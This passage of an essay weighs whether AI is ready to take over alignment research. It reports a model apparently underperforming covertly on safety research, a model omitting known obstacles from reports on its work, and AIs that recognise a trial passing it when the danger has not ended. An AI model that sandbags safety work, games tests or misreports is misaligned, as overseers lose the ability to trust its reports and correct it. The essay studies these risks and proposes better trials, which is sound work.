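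The same problem weakens the trial described earlier, in which a pass raised the chance that the danger had ended from one in three to 70%. If AIs that recognised the trial could pass it 80% of the time when the danger had not ended, a pass would raise the chance only to 37%. OpenAI accepts the general point, writing in a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

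There is also some evidence that a model has held back on safety research itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, calls this extremely alarming even if the model is not directly dangerous, because an AI that quietly weakened safety research could help make its successors misaligned too. The finding supports Shlegeris's view that sabotage by early AI deserves serious attention. GPT-6.2 Astra more often fails to mention known obstacles when it reports on its work, a less sinister fault that would also matter in a researcher.

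None of the 2026 results comes close to showing that AI is ready for the kind of handover Greenblatt describes. They do support giving AI more of the research that people can check, while people keep authority over what to build.

A better trial of readiness would use hard problems whose answers the AIs could not know. For example, researchers could plant subtle errors in alignment research and measure how often AI reviewers found them, or give AIs problems that people had solved only after the AIs' training ended. If the AIs did well repeatedly, and equally well when they had no reason to suspect a test, people would have much better reason to trust them. But the trial would not test the AIs on problems that nobody had solved. They would work on such problems after a handover, and a convincing mistake would be hardest to notice there.
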